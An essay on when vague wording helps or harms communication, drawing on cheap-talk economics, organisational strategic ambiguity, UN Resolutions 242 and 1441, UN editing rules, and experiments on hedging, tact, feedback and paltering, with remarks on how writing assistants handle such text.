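A vague message can also carry information that a precise one couldn't, because the recipient has more reason to believe the vague one. This result comes from economics, and the supplier whose phase two is late can illustrate it.

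Suppose the delay could be anything from zero to ten weeks, all equally likely, and only the supplier knows which. The client wants to allow exactly the right number of weeks, but the supplier wants the client to allow one extra as a cushion. If the client believed exact figures, a supplier facing a three-week delay would write "four". The client would learn to subtract a week, the supplier would add another, and before long the figures would mean nothing.

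The client can still believe the supplier if it uses two rough messages. Suppose "a short delay" means under three weeks and "a long delay" means anything more. The client allows 1.5 weeks for a short delay and 6.5 for a long one, the midpoints of the two ranges. A supplier facing a delay of exactly three weeks wants the client to allow four, which is 2.5 weeks away from either response, so it has no reason to prefer either message. For any other delay, the supplier does better with the accurate message, so it never gains by lying and the client can believe it. The client's average squared error falls from 8.3 with no message to 3.1.

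Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that, under standard assumptions, the sender in this kind of communication always ends up reporting only which range the truth lies in. The closer the two sides' interests are, the finer the ranges can be. If the supplier wanted a cushion of only half a week, it could use three categories. If it wanted two and a half weeks or more, its messages would convey no useful information. Lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* add the extreme case, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss and talk achieves nothing.

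In this model, both sides would do better on average if the supplier could commit itself to telling the exact truth, and the rough message is the best they can manage when it can't. Real suppliers often can, because the client will eventually find out the true date and may have other contracts to award. The model also uses categories with exact boundaries, so it explains only why people leave out detail, not why they use words whose boundaries are unclear. Still, it gives an editor a reason to hesitate before changing "a few weeks" to "three weeks", because a client who suspects padding may trust the rough phrase more.

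### Agreement without a shared meaning

With more than two parties, vagueness can do something else. Suppose the supplier, the client's engineers and the client's finance department all have to approve a notice, and they settle on this:

> Phase two will proceed at a pace that protects quality.

The engineers expect more testing, finance expects not to pay for overtime, and the supplier expects a later date. Because the agreement is vague, all of them can sign it and start work on Monday.

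The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued in 1984 that organisations depend on deliberately ambiguous statements, and he introduced the term "strategic ambiguity" for their use. *Ambiguity in Organization Theory* (Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara, 2023) explains that he was arguing against the view that clearer communication is always better. People with different aims can agree on an abstract statement because each reads it in their own way, a result he called "unified diversity". He thought ambiguity could also help an organisation change its goals while its members kept a sense of continuity, and help people in privileged positions keep those positions.

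Eisenberg insisted that strategic ambiguity depends on how far the source has narrowed the possible interpretations, and on whether the recipient's interpretation matches what the source intended. It isn't a property of the message itself, so even detailed, specific language can be ambiguous. Evans (2009), reviewing his collected essays in *Eric M. Eisenberg, Strategic Ambiguities*, reports that Eisenberg later came to regard this definition as problematic. But if it is even roughly right, an assistant would have to know who will read a draft, and what each reader wants, to recognise strategic ambiguity in it.

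*Strategic ambiguity as a rhetorical resource for enabling multiple interests* (Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw, 2010) is a three-year study of a British business school pursuing "internationalization", a goal that different groups in the school interpreted to suit themselves. The groups never agreed on one meaning, but they moved between arguing for their own interests and accommodating the school's, which was enough for collective action "at least of a temporary nature".

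Critics of Eisenberg's view have concentrated on what happens after people agree to ambiguous wording. Cappellaro and colleagues describe a merger in which the drafters removed details from a principle about services at each site so that people could sign it comfortably. They also cite the case as evidence that such ambiguity can later lead to internal contradiction. In a study of responsible investment, a highly ambiguous framing gave a false impression of progress and hid the parties' differences. One proposed compromise is that vagueness helps to launch a change but hinders the people who have to carry it out.

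A more serious criticism concerns power. Managers may keep an instruction vague so that subordinates take the blame for misreading it. Vague wording also does not guarantee that readers feel free to interpret it. The Institute for Public Relations summarises a workplace study in which employees understood ambiguous messages as their managers told them to. Eisenberg acknowledged that others had faulted him for neglecting domination, and Evans thinks he should have said more about ethics.

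*The Burden of Ambiguity* (2018), a case study of a cooperative, found both effects in one organisation. Vague job descriptions made key positions unworkable and brought on a crisis, but the members were able to reinterpret their goals and make the changes they needed to become solvent because the bylaws were vague too. This is a single case, but it suggests that, as a rule of thumb, an editor should leave a shared aim open if people need it open, and query vagueness about who has to do what. By that test the phase-two notice is fine as a statement of intent, though somebody will still have to tell the engineers which tests to run.

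### When a model settles an open term

A writing assistant can end such an agreement without being asked to. If the supplier's office asks for a clearer version of the notice, the assistant may write that phase two will finish three weeks later to allow for extra testing. Finance, which thought it had agreed to avoid extra costs, then objects.

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call the general problem "ambiguity collapse", which occurs when a language model meets a term with several legitimate interpretations and settles on one, bypassing the discussion in which people would normally work out the meaning. They use "ambiguity" to include vagueness, but exclude words that have one clearly correct sense in context. Their examples include a school district that asked ChatGPT which library books depicted "sex acts", and a hiring manager who asks a model for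 the most "qualified" candidate.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues sort the possible harms by where they occur. People may lose the chance to deliberate and learn from it. The answer may hide reasonable alternatives or present the model's value judgement as a neutral fact. Across society, one interpretation may become the default because so many people consult the same few systems. Human institutions settle meanings too, but the researchers argue that a court or committee has procedures and identifiable members whom others can challenge, whereas users tend to treat a model's confident prose as the final answer.

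The harm closest to the phase-two notice is what they call coalition fracture. A slogan such as "we are the 99%" can unite people angry about debt, housing and wages because it gives little detail, and diplomats leave clauses open for similar reasons. When a system fixes the meaning, the parties discover that they meant different things and may stop cooperating. In one of the examples, a machine learning system used in criminal justice needs an explicit objective, so policymakers have to choose between aims they had previously left unranked.

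The paper is conceptual. Its stated purpose is to identify and explain a pattern, and it calls for empirical work to measure the harms. It doesn't document a case of a language model breaking up a coalition, or estimate how often models remove useful ambiguity. Most of its cases involve models that interpret or classify, so applying it to a rewritten email is a fairly small extrapolation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues do mention literary translation, where a model may render a deliberately layered phrase as one fixed expression that later editions then copy.

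According to the paper, models need not preserve every ambiguity. They often have to choose an interpretation to be useful, and the choice matters only when it causes one of the harms the paper lists. Eisenberg's critics would go further, since the finance department might be better off discovering the disagreement before the work starts than after the bill arrives. The paper's remedies include training models to notice when a request has several readings, and interfaces that show alternatives side by side with a short note on how they differ. An assistant editing the notice could correct the grammar, keep "a pace that protects quality", and ask whether everyone who approved the wording has also agreed to a date.

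## Diplomatic texts and the rules of human editors and interpreters

The phase-two notice is invented, but diplomats have negotiated real agreements of the same kind and left long records of how they did it. Two UN Security Council resolutions are especially well documented. The Council adopted both unanimously, but its members soon disagreed about what the texts meant.

### Resolution 242 and the missing "the"

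In June 1967 Israel fought a six-day war against its Arab neighbours and occupied the Sinai Peninsula, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights. On 22 November the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 242, whose principles for a peace settlement included the "withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French version, which has equal authority, has "des territoires occupés". Since "des" here combines the words for "from" and "the", the French most naturally means all the territories. The English could mean all of them or only some.

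The Arab states wanted a full withdrawal, and several drafts before the Council called for one from "all the territories". Israel wanted to negotiate new borders. Lynk's *Conceived in Law* describes how the British ambassador, Lord Caradon, put together a text that might satisfy enough people. He took the withdrawal clause from an American draft. Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, had vetted that draft and insisted that the clause contain neither "the" nor "all". Caradon took a line about "the inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war" from the rival drafts. He pointed to the indefinite wording when he lobbied the Americans and Israelis, and stressed the line on inadmissibility with the Arab, Soviet and third-world delegations.

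Neither side got everything it wanted. McHugo's *Resolution 242* uses the British mission's file to show that Caradon also added the words "in the recent conflict". Eban protested that the phrase turned the clause into a "mathematically precise formula for restoring the June 4 Map", meaning the pre-war lines. The American, Canadian and Danish delegates asked Caradon to delete that phrase and the line on inadmissibility, but he kept both. According to Israel's UN ambassador, Caradon also tried to insert "the", but dropped it when the Americans and Israelis objected.

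The record of the UN Security Council's *1382nd Meeting* (1967) shows delegates openly disagreeing about what the draft required. Before the vote, India's delegate said he understood it to require withdrawal from "all the territories" and would vote on that basis. Caradon, speaking next, said that on interpretation "each delegation rightly speaks only for itself". After the vote, Eban, who had no vote, told India not to read into the text "adjectives and place-names" that the negotiators had deliberately left out. The Soviet delegate said he shared India's reading. Argentina's delegate had voted in favour too, but would have preferred a clearer text that said "all the territories".

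Lawyers have argued about the clause ever since. McHugo, who thinks it requires a full withdrawal, compares it to a notice saying that dogs must be on the lead near ponds in the park. Nobody takes this to mean only some dogs or some ponds. The comparison shows that English can convey "all" without the word, but it works partly because the notice is a rule. If a newspaper reported that a firm had withdrawn "from markets entered last year", most readers would be unsure whether it had left every one. The clause resembles both examples, because it states a principle about a single event.

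McHugo also counts ten of the fifteen Council members as having said or implied that the withdrawal had to be complete. Six said so fairly plainly. The other four include Britain, whose delegate had just declined to speak for anyone else, and Argentina, whose complaint about unclear wording is poor evidence that the wording was clear.

On the other side, the Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs has published a chapter arguing that the Council did not ask Israel to leave all the territories. Meir Rosenne (2012), in *Understanding UN Security Council Resolution 242*, goes further and argues that the resolution provides the basis for a legal right to defensible borders. Supporters of the Israeli reading often point out that the Soviet Union tried to add "all" and failed. McHugo replies that the resolution doesn't say "some" either.

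Sources disagree about how the French text came to differ from the English. Byers (2004), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, quotes the French lawyer Guy de Lacharrière, who wrote that some delegations would accept the text only in English and others only in French, so the mismatch was a condition of agreement. Another lawyer, Shabtai Rosenne, thought that any ambiguity was unintentional. Lapidoth, in *Security Council Resolution 242 at Twenty Five*, quotes Eugene Rostow, a senior American official at the time, who wrote that the British and American governments queried the French wording at once and were told that French offered no other solution. If he was right, the translation nearly settled, for grammatical reasons, a question that the diplomats had deliberately left open in English.

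The resolution passed, whereas two earlier texts demanding a full withdrawal had failed to win the necessary two-thirds majority in the UN General Assembly. It provided for an envoy to the region, and Argentina's delegate understood that the parties would cooperate with the envoy. Egypt and Israel referred to the resolution in their 1979 peace treaty, and Palquest records that Israel withdrew to the international border under that treaty. Because the treaty specified the border, the missing "the" in the resolution no longer mattered between those two countries.

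Lynk credits UN Security Council Resolution 242 with the treaties that Israel signed with Egypt and Jordan, but he argues that its ambiguity also let Israel claim compliance while it continued to occupy and settle the land it valued most. In 2007, he counted the Sinai as the only one of the five territories captured in 1967 that Israel had returned in full.

### Resolution 1441 and the Iraq war

On 8 November 2002, after eight weeks of negotiation, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to disarm. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded, claiming that the Council had authorised them to. France and Russia maintained that it hadn't. Byers argues that both sides could make a plausible case from the resolution's text, and that the Council's members knew this when they voted.

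The wording of Resolution 1441 helped both those who argued that the Security Council had authorised force and those who argued that it had not. The case for authorisation began with two older resolutions. Resolution 678 (1990) had authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the area, and Resolution 687 (1991) set the terms of the ceasefire, including disarmament. Britain's attorney general argued that the ceasefire had suspended the permission to use force without ending it, so a material breach of the terms would revive the permission. Opponents replied that the permission had ended in 1991 and that only the Council could give a new one.

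| What the Council wrote in 2002 | How it helped the case for authorisation | How it helped the case against |
|---|---|---|
| It recalled Resolution 678 | The old permission must still be in force | "Recalling" a resolution only gives background |
| Iraq was in "material breach" | Everyone knew that Washington and London thought a breach revived the permission | The Council attached no legal consequence to the finding |
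| It would meet to "consider the situation" if inspectors reported a failure | Members had to discuss the matter, and a proposal to require a decision had failed | The Council expected to deal with the matter itself |
| Iraq would face "serious consequences" | Iraq had received a clear warning | The Council avoided "all necessary means", its usual words for permitting force |

Byers infers mainly from the text that the ambiguity was intentional. Governments that had spent eight weeks trying to secure or deny an authorisation would hardly have left both arguments open by accident. Press reports from after the invasion support him. According to them, the French ambassador in Washington privately advised the Americans in February 2003 to drop their attempt at a second resolution and "agree to disagree". He warned that if they tried and failed, nobody could doubt that the war was illegal.

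Each government could sincerely believe its own reading. Byers explains that American and British lawyers tended to ask what the Council was trying to achieve, while many other states held it to its exact words.

Most members had something to gain from the compromise. Weapons inspectors went back to Iraq, and the war didn't start that winter. The British government got a legal argument it badly needed at home. In a poll in March 2003, 76% of respondents favoured contributing troops if the Council decided on military action, but only 32% did if the United States attacked without a majority on the Council. France and Russia opposed the war, but they had reason to fear that if the American government had no UN resolution to cite, it would justify the war by a broad new doctrine of self-defence, weakening the rules on force for everybody. Byers thinks an unclear resolution limited that damage,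 and he calls intentional ambiguity "a legal safety valve that helps to buy time".

The ambiguity in Resolution 1441 gained about four months before the invasion of Iraq. The invasion then set off a long dispute over its legality, and many people saw the quarrel over the resolution as a profound crisis for the UN. Byers also notes that states became warier, and that Council members worded their next resolutions on Iraq tightly so that nobody could claim the Council had approved the war after the event.

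Byers concludes that the ambiguities served the interests of all the Council's members. But Iraq wasn't a member, and neither were the Palestinians in 1967, whose absence from the discussions the Syrian delegate complained about. Vague wording may suit the people who negotiate it much better than the people it affects. For this reason, the German lawyer Jochen Frowein, whom Byers quotes, argues that a resolution against a state should mean what a neutral observer would take it to mean, whatever its drafters privately intended.

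### Whether plainer wording would have done better

We can't settle this from the documents. The votes in the General Assembly suggest that a clearer text would have been hard to pass in 1967. But the Council might have agreed on one a few months later, or a clear text might have passed and changed nothing, because the parties were fighting over land rather than wording. For Iraq, Byers thinks the only alternative to an ambiguous resolution was no resolution, and nobody can check what would have happened without one.

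Documents also don't always show what people intended. McHugo warns that diplomats' later statements may serve undisclosed purposes, and the British file he used ends just before the draft was introduced. Byers accepts that accidental ambiguity is almost inevitable when delegates negotiate under time pressure. The choice of cases is another problem, because scholars write about vague clauses that caused trouble or made history. A vague clause that worked for a year and was then replaced by a clearer one would attract little attention.

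Vague wording can favour one side. Byers discusses a clause in the world trade agreement on intellectual property that lets states refuse patents on plants but requires them to protect plant varieties, by patents or another effective system. He suspects the negotiators left this contradiction in on purpose and agreed to review it after four years. Because the agreement as a whole aims for strong intellectual property rules, he expects the review to favour states that want more protection. An editor who leaves such a clause unchanged preserves a compromise, but may also preserve one side's advantage.

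### The rules for people in the middle

Guidance for delegations from the United Nations (2018) acknowledges that negotiators sometimes use "constructive ambiguity" deliberately to reach agreement on a sensitive text. After a resolution passes, UN editors compare the six language versions and correct differences in meaning. They consult the sponsor and aim to make the message the same in every language while "preserving the desired level of vagueness". An editor today ought to notice a mismatch like "des territoires" during this comparison, although according to Rostow, people noticed it in 1967 and still couldn't find better French.

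The guidance bars editors from making changes that alter meaning, and has them consult the drafter whenever a question of language affects substance. For example, an editor who finds "including, inter alia" deletes one of the two terms, because they mean the same thing. But if a draft has the Assembly "reiterate" something it never said before, the editor asks the sponsor for a more suitable verb.

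Editors routinely change "the summer of 2014" to "the third quarter of 2014" because the seasons differ between hemispheres. The change is usually harmless, since presumably nobody negotiated over the word "summer", but it assumes that the drafter meant the northern summer.

A later set of United Nations slides adds that editors correct grammar and punctuation without consulting anyone, so delegates must tell them about any closely negotiated wording, including punctuation. These editors are specialists who know that they are handling negotiated texts, but even they can't be expected to tell from the text alone which commas were negotiated.

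Cao and Zhao (2008), in *Translation at the United Nations as Specialised Translation*, advise translators not to clarify vague or ambiguous wording in a negotiated instrument, because doing so may upset the balance between the parties. But they admit that it is hard to tell deliberate obscurity from accidental obscurity, because many drafters are writing in a second language.

Court interpreters generally work under a similar rule for speech. Their professional codes typically call for them to keep a witness's hedges, hesitations and level of formality, and to add no explanations. If they tidied up a rambling answer, the witness would seem to the court more certain or better educated than they are. When a word has two meanings and the other language forces a choice, the interpreter should tell the court and ask to clarify. The lawyers then decide whether to press the witness for a plainer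 answer.

Editors and interpreters work under much the same rules. They are expected to keep the author's vagueness where they can, ask when they can't or when a correction might affect the substance, and avoid settling the meaning silently. The rules don't show how often editors and interpreters manage to follow them.

### What a writing assistant would need to know

A writing assistant that receives the phase-two notice doesn't know that the engineers and the finance department argued for an afternoon over "a pace that protects quality". A UN editor knows that delegates have negotiated the document and can contact its sponsor. The assistant can question only its user, who may not have been present for that argument.

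An assistant can ask questions more easily than a UN editor can. The UN allows about 48 hours to edit, translate, proofread and reproduce a draft resolution, so every query to a sponsor uses up scarce time. The person who pasted the notice into the assistant is usually still at the keyboard and can answer in seconds.

The UN's practice of asking authors to identify sensitive passages would transfer easily to everyday writing. The person supplying the text could add a note like "leave the second sentence alone, we argued about it", and an assistant could invite such a note before editing anything that several people have signed. Without one, the assistant has to be careful even with grammar. A proofreader who added the seemingly missing "the" before "territories" in "from territories occupied in the recent conflict" would have decided the most disputed question in the resolution.

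### AI in diplomatic drafting

Diplomats have begun to try AI tools. In *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*, Pérez-Hernández, himself a diplomat, describes a typical day in which a colleague pastes a draft resolution into a chatbot and asks for a summary. He wants AI agents to go further and write first drafts that respect diplomatic conventions, such as the difference between "took note of", which is neutral, and "welcomed", which implies approval. A model can learn such conventions because people have written them down. He doubts that it could tell a diplomat what other delegations meant or "what they left unsaid". His evidence comes from his own experiments, including simulated embassies, not from official practice.

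The Carnegie Council's *Large Language Models (LLMs) & Diplomacy* covers workshops held in 2023 and 2024. The organisers expected some parties to be strongly tempted to use language models for resolutions, memoranda and communiqués. Neither source documents a negotiated text that a model drafted or translated in 2025 or 2026.

Summaries may be the more immediate risk, since a diplomat can ask for one without anybody else knowing. If the chatbot wrote that Resolution 242 calls on Israel to withdraw "from the occupied territories", the added "the" would make the summary match India's reading rather than Israel's. A reader who didn't know about the dispute would have no reason to check.

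## Experiments on negotiation and on messages that are misread

Researchers can test the wording of small messages more directly than that of Security Council Resolution 242, since the Council's vote can't be rerun with a clearer text. They can give similar people different wordings, or ask a sender and a recipient separately what a message meant. The studies below involve no AI. They support vagueness less than theories of politeness and deniability might suggest, partly because several of the benefits come from considerate wording that is also quite explicit.

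### Kind wording in disputes

*Sticks and Stones* (Brett, Olekalns and colleagues, 2007) analysed the text of 386 disputes between eBay buyers and sellers. The two sides were more likely to settle when a writer explained what had caused the problem, and less likely when a writer expressed negative emotions or gave orders. This held after the researchers allowed for features of the dispute, such as whether a buyer or a seller had filed the complaint.

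An explanation protects face because it suggests that nobody acted in bad faith, and it does so without being vague. "I was in hospital, so your parcel went out late" is more informative than "there may have been a delay". An assistant that replaced "Refund me today!" in a complaint with a question about what had gone wrong would help both sides save face without hiding anything. The study can't prove that the wording caused the settlements, since people with hopeless disputes may write angrier messages.

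Research on political disagreement distinguishes hedges from other kinds of courtesy. In *Conversational receptiveness* (2020), Yeomans, Minson and colleagues trained an algorithm to recognise language that makes people feel an opponent is engaging with their view. When government executives discussed contentious policies, those who scored higher on this measure struck their partners as better teammates and advisers. Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. In an experiment, writers who followed a short "recipe" based on the algorithm seemed more persuasive and more desirable to work with again.

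Hedges are a small part of what makes writing seem receptive. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, a follow-up by the same research group, lists the weight that an updated algorithm gives to each feature. Agreement and acknowledgement, in phrases such as "you are right" and "I understand", each get about 0.26. Hedges such as "maybe" and markers of opinion such as "I think" get about 0.04. Negations such as "would not" count against the writer, at −0.07. These weights describe what readers noticed in one set of texts and don't measure the effect of adding a "maybe", but the gap between acknowledgement and hedging is wide enough to matter to anyone asked to soften a reply.

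Suppose the client wants to refuse the supplier's later date. The client could write, "It could perhaps be somewhat difficult for us to move things," or, "I understand that your subcontractor let you down, and you're right that we shouldn't rush the testing. Our crew arrives on the 3rd, so we need the original date." The second version has no hedges, and the algorithm would probably score it higher. According to slides from the Harvard Kennedy School, people told to sound more receptive use the wrong cues, becoming polite and formal instead of engaging with the other person. Someone who asks an assistant to "make this more diplomatic" may be making the same mistake.

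The follow-up also tested whether opponents take advantage of a receptive writer, which would be a good reason to be blunt. In preregistered experiments, opponents instead became more receptive themselves. However, the follow-up describes the earlier Wikipedia result as correlational. *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018) also examined Wikipedia discussions that began civilly. Discussions that opened with hedges, thanks or greetings were more likely to stay civil, while direct questions and sentences beginning with "you" more often preceded a personal attack. This is some support for hedging, but editors who are already annoyed probably hedge less, so the hedging itself may not have kept the discussions civil.

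### Letting an offer carry the information

Negotiators can be indirect about what they want most, as well as about their opinions. Researchers often describe Japanese communication as high-context, meaning that speakers leave much to shared background, and American communication as low-context, meaning that speakers put the meaning into the words. Adair, Okumura and Brett (2001), in *Negotiation behavior when cultures collide*, coded transcripts of Japanese and American managers in the same bargaining exercise, in which both sides could gain by trading concessions. The Americans exchanged information directly with both Americans and Japanese. The Japanese exchanged information indirectly among themselves and tried harder to influence each other, but changed their approach with Americans.

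In this research, direct exchange means asking about priorities and stating them. Indirect exchange mostly means making offers and letting the other side work out the priorities behind them. Suppose each extra week on phase two is worth £4,000 to the supplier and costs the client £1,000. The supplier offers £6,000 off the price in return for three more weeks. The supplier would gain 12,000 − 6,000 = £6,000 and the client 6,000 − 3,000 = £3,000, so both should accept.

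The client also learns from the offer that a week is worth at least £2,000 to the supplier, who would otherwise lose money on it. The client can propose other trades on that basis, but doesn't learn the real figure of £4,000. If an assistant "clarified" the covering email by adding that the extra time was worth far more to the supplier than the discount, the client could reasonably ask for £9,000.

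This works only if the recipient treats offers as clues. Brett and Okumura (1998), in *Inter and Intra-Cultural Negotiation*, compared 47 American pairs, 18 Japanese pairs and 30 mixed pairs in a simulated negotiation. Mixed pairs achieved lower joint gains than either American or Japanese pairs. They understood less about each other's priorities and were worse at using what they did understand to reach a good deal, so unnoticed hints were only part of the problem. Language may also have contributed, because at least one person in a mixed pair is normally working in a foreign language.

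Eighteen Japanese pairs is a small group, and the evidence is old. *Looking inside Japanese-Japanese Intracultural Business Negotiation* points out that much of what researchers believe about Japanese negotiators comes from the bubble economy of 1986 to 1991 and just after, and that Adair and colleagues gathered their data in the late 1990s. An assistant that made every email to Tokyo more indirect because of these studies would be relying on how a few dozen managers bargained a generation ago, and ignoring the finding that Japanese managers adapted to Americans.

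### Senders who overrate their own clarity

A hint works only if the recipient understands it, and senders are poor judges of whether that will happen. In one of the five experiments in *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005), 30 pairs of students exchanged short statements about everyday subjects such as campus food, and the recipient had to say whether each was sincere or sarcastic. Senders expected recipients to be right about 78% of the time, whether the statements were emailed or spoken. Recipients were right 73% of the time by voice but only 56% by email, where guessing would have given 50%.

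Kruger and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own perspective. Senders "hear" the intended tone as they write and forget that the recipient can't. In a later experiment, senders became less overconfident after reading their messages aloud in the opposite tone. An employee could test an email about her "role and pay" the same way, by reading it aloud as though she had no other offer and just wanted a chat.

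Sarcasm in isolated sentences between strangers is a hard test of understanding, because the words mean the reverse of what the writer intends and the reader has little context. A client who reads "we may need to look again at the timing" can use the contract and the calendar to interpret it. One might therefore expect people who know each other well to misread each other less.

In *The closeness-communication bias*, Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) asked people to convey particular meanings with ambiguous phrases, sometimes to a friend or spouse and sometimes to a stranger. Speakers overestimated their success more with the people they were close to. Savitsky and colleagues favour the explanation that we watch for misunderstandings with strangers and relax with friends. Two people who have worked together for years share background that makes hints easier to read, but they may overestimate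 how much it helps. The phrases in these experiments had nothing to do with the pairs' shared history, so the results don't show that hints between old colleagues usually fail.

### When readers can't agree on what is tact

Readers of softened bad news also have to decide whether the softening is sincere. Bonnefon, Feeney and Villejoubert (2009), in *When some is actually all*, asked 53 students in Toulouse to imagine that the five other members of a poetry club had discussed their poem, and that one of them reported, "Some people hated your poem." 58% ruled out the possibility that everyone had hated it. When the report was that some people *loved* the poem, or a recipe in a matching story, 83% ruled out the possibility that everyone had loved it.

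Politeness theory would predict this difference, since a kind speaker might say "some" to spare the listener's feelings. For anyone editing a message, the split among readers matters more than the direction of the difference, because they divided almost evenly over whether the same short sentence meant the verdict was mixed or unanimous.

A second experiment, with 120 students in Durham, varied who was being criticised. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how likely a speaker was to say "some people hated it" if all six people had. The average rating was 5.6 when the listener had cooked the chilli or organised the trip, but 4.3 when a stranger had. So someone who is told by email that "some reviewers had concerns" about their report may read this as a tactful way of saying that they all did, while a manager who is forwarded the email is more likely to think that only some did.

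Recognising tact also takes effort. Bonnefon, De Neys and Feeney (2011), in *Processing Scalar Inferences in Face-Threatening Contexts*, gave similar stories to 356 students in Leuven, half of whom had to remember a pattern of dots while they answered. When told that some people hated their speech or trip, 55% of the students without dots to remember thought everyone might have, compared with 44% of those with dots. Even without the dots, students who reached that conclusion took longer (13.9 seconds) than those who interpreted "some" as "not all" (10.2 seconds).

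Bonnefon, Feeney and De Neys (2011), in *The Risk of Polite Misunderstandings*, argue that the confusion politeness causes is useful when little depends on it, but dangerous when a crew is handling an emergency or a patient is choosing a treatment. People soften a message most when the news is bad, and bad news often arrives when the recipient is already under strain.

The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. Remembering four dots is a mild distraction compared with an engine fire, there were only two stories, and the answers had no consequences. Still, a difference of eleven percentage points among students makes it plausible that a busy client skimming sixty emails will take "we may need to look again at the timing" more literally than the supplier hoped.

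Readers can also see tact where the writer intended none. In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert discuss why people told that an illness is "possible" think it more probable the more severe it is, and argue that they mistake the word for tact. A doctor who is unsure may then frighten a patient who thinks the doctor is softening bad news. An assistant that deletes "possible" makes this worse, and one that keeps it leaves the patient guessing. It would be better to give a figure, if the doctor has one, or to write "I don't know yet, and the scan will tell us", if that is true.

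*A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* observes that most of this research examines how people interpret softening, and much less of it examines what speakers mean by it. Clelland's doctoral thesis helps fill that gap with eight preregistered experiments and 4,143 participants. Speakers with threatening but uncertain news tended to be subtly indirect and avoided explicit terms such as "possibly". They also used words like "some" and "many" to play down how likely the threat was. Readers who suspect tact are therefore sometimes right, which is partly why it is so hard for a writer who sincerely means "some" to be understood that way.

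### Feedback and warnings between ranks

Managers soften criticism of their employees and often believe they have been clear. In *The Illusion of Transparency in Performance Appraisals*, Schaerer, Kern and colleagues (2018) report six studies with about 1,900 people, using real appraisals in one organisation and role-plays with MBA students, undergraduates and online participants. Managers overestimated how accurately employees understood their assessments, especially when the feedback was negative. Employees thought they had done better than the manager meant to tell them.

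The researchers traced the problem to managers, who gave negative feedback more indirectly because they weren't motivated enough to make it accurate. When the researchers gave managers reasons to care about accuracy, the gap shrank. They found no sign that employees were hearing what they wanted to hear. Role-plays probably understate how much managers dread these conversations with real colleagues, but appraisals from an actual workplace gave similar results.

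An assistant has a strong reason to speak up when a manager writes "there may be some room to grow in how you handle deadlines" about someone who is close to losing their job. The manager is probably not being vague on purpose. They want to be kind and to be understood, but the employee will not understand how serious the problem is. "You missed four of your six deadlines this quarter, and I want to help you fix that" is still considerate, and the employee can act on it.

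Softening a message to someone more senior can have worse results. In January 1982, a first officer on an Air Florida flight leaving Washington in the snow remarked on the ice building up nearby, and during the take-off he told the captain that something didn't look right. The captain thought the readings were fine, and the first officer never told him to stop. The plane hit a bridge and went into the Potomac, killing 78 people.

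In a 1988 study, the linguist Charlotte Linde examined how crews spoke in accident recordings and simulated flights. Crew members softened their words more when speaking to a superior, and the crew was less likely to take up a new topic when it was raised in softened language. Accident recordings are a biased sample because nobody transcribes the uneventful flights on which a captain acts on a hint. The simulated flights partly make up for this.

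Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu asked pilots how they would get a colleague to correct a mistake. Captains tended to use commands, and first officers tended to use hints. When pilots judged which wordings would work best, they preferred something in between, along the lines of "We need to turn away from that storm now." The "we" presents the problem as shared, which protects the captain's face, and the required action is still clear. The flights were hypothetical, so the results show only what pilots think works.

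Airlines began teaching crews to put clarity ahead of politeness when passing on upsetting information without waiting for conclusive proof. By 2011, according to Bonnefon and colleagues, airlines around the world had been doing this for more than two decades.

Junior staff also read too much into messages from their superiors. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Missed Signals* (2006) describes a manager, Kenny, who emailed his employees that he would "really like" them at an event. They took this as a "commandment from on high". This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that an assistant that changed "It would be great if you could come" to "Please attend" might be giving an order the manager never intended. If attendance is optional, the manager should say so.

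### True statements that mislead

The senders so far, including the supplier who hinted about phase two, have mostly wanted recipients to reach the right conclusion, or at least not a false one. Now suppose the client writes back, "Will you finish on time?" and the supplier answers, "We've hit every milestone so far." The answer is true, but the supplier knows the work will be late and wants the client to believe it won't be.

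*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports two pilot surveys and six experiments on paltering, which is using true statements, rather than lies or silence, to actively create a false impression. In one survey, more than half of 184 business executives said they had paltered in some or most of their negotiations. Many negotiators preferred it to lying.

People who paltered defended it by pointing out that what they had said was true. When the people they misled found out, they focused on the false impression and judged the speaker much less ethical than the speaker did. They were harsher still when the statement had answered a direct question, as the supplier's does. In the short run, people who paltered tended to get a larger share of the deal than those who told the truth. But paltering made deadlock more likely and damaged their reputations when the other side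 found out.

In real negotiations the other side often won't find out it was misled, so paltering may harm a typical negotiator's reputation less than it did in these experiments. That makes paltering more tempting, and more of a problem for an assistant asked to "keep the reply positive". The assistant can object without knowing the supplier's character if the brief mentions a three-week delay, the client has asked a direct question, and the draft answer would lead the client to believe there is no delay. It could suggest "I can't confirm the date yet, and I'll write to you by Thursday", which reveals no more than the supplier wants to and doesn't mislead the client.

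Cases are harder when the recipient might draw either conclusion. A hint is deniable because it also has an innocent reading, and some recipients will believe that reading. The employee who asks to discuss her "role and pay" doesn't mean to deceive a manager who misses the hint, and the manager loses little by missing it. But a client who misses the supplier's hint may book a crew for the wrong week. Both emails are equally vague, so an assistant has to consider what the recipient will do if they misread the hint.

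### Conditions that favour hints, and conditions that count against them

None of these studies took one vague message and sent it under every relevant condition, so any list of conditions is partly inference.

Shared conventions have the most direct support as an aid to understanding hints. In Brett and Okumura's negotiations, pairs from the same country did better than mixed pairs, though the study compared pairs as a whole and didn't isolate the effect of hints. A reader with different habits, or one the writer knows nothing about, will probably miss more of what the writer implies.

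The case for hinting within an ongoing relationship is weaker than it looks, because Savitsky and colleagues found that close partners were the most overconfident about being understood. A long relationship may therefore be a poor reason to assume that the other person has understood, though it may still be a good reason to be gentle. People who will meet again have more reason to protect each other's face, and more to lose if one of them feels misled, although this is an inference from the theory and from the reputational damage in the paltering experiments.

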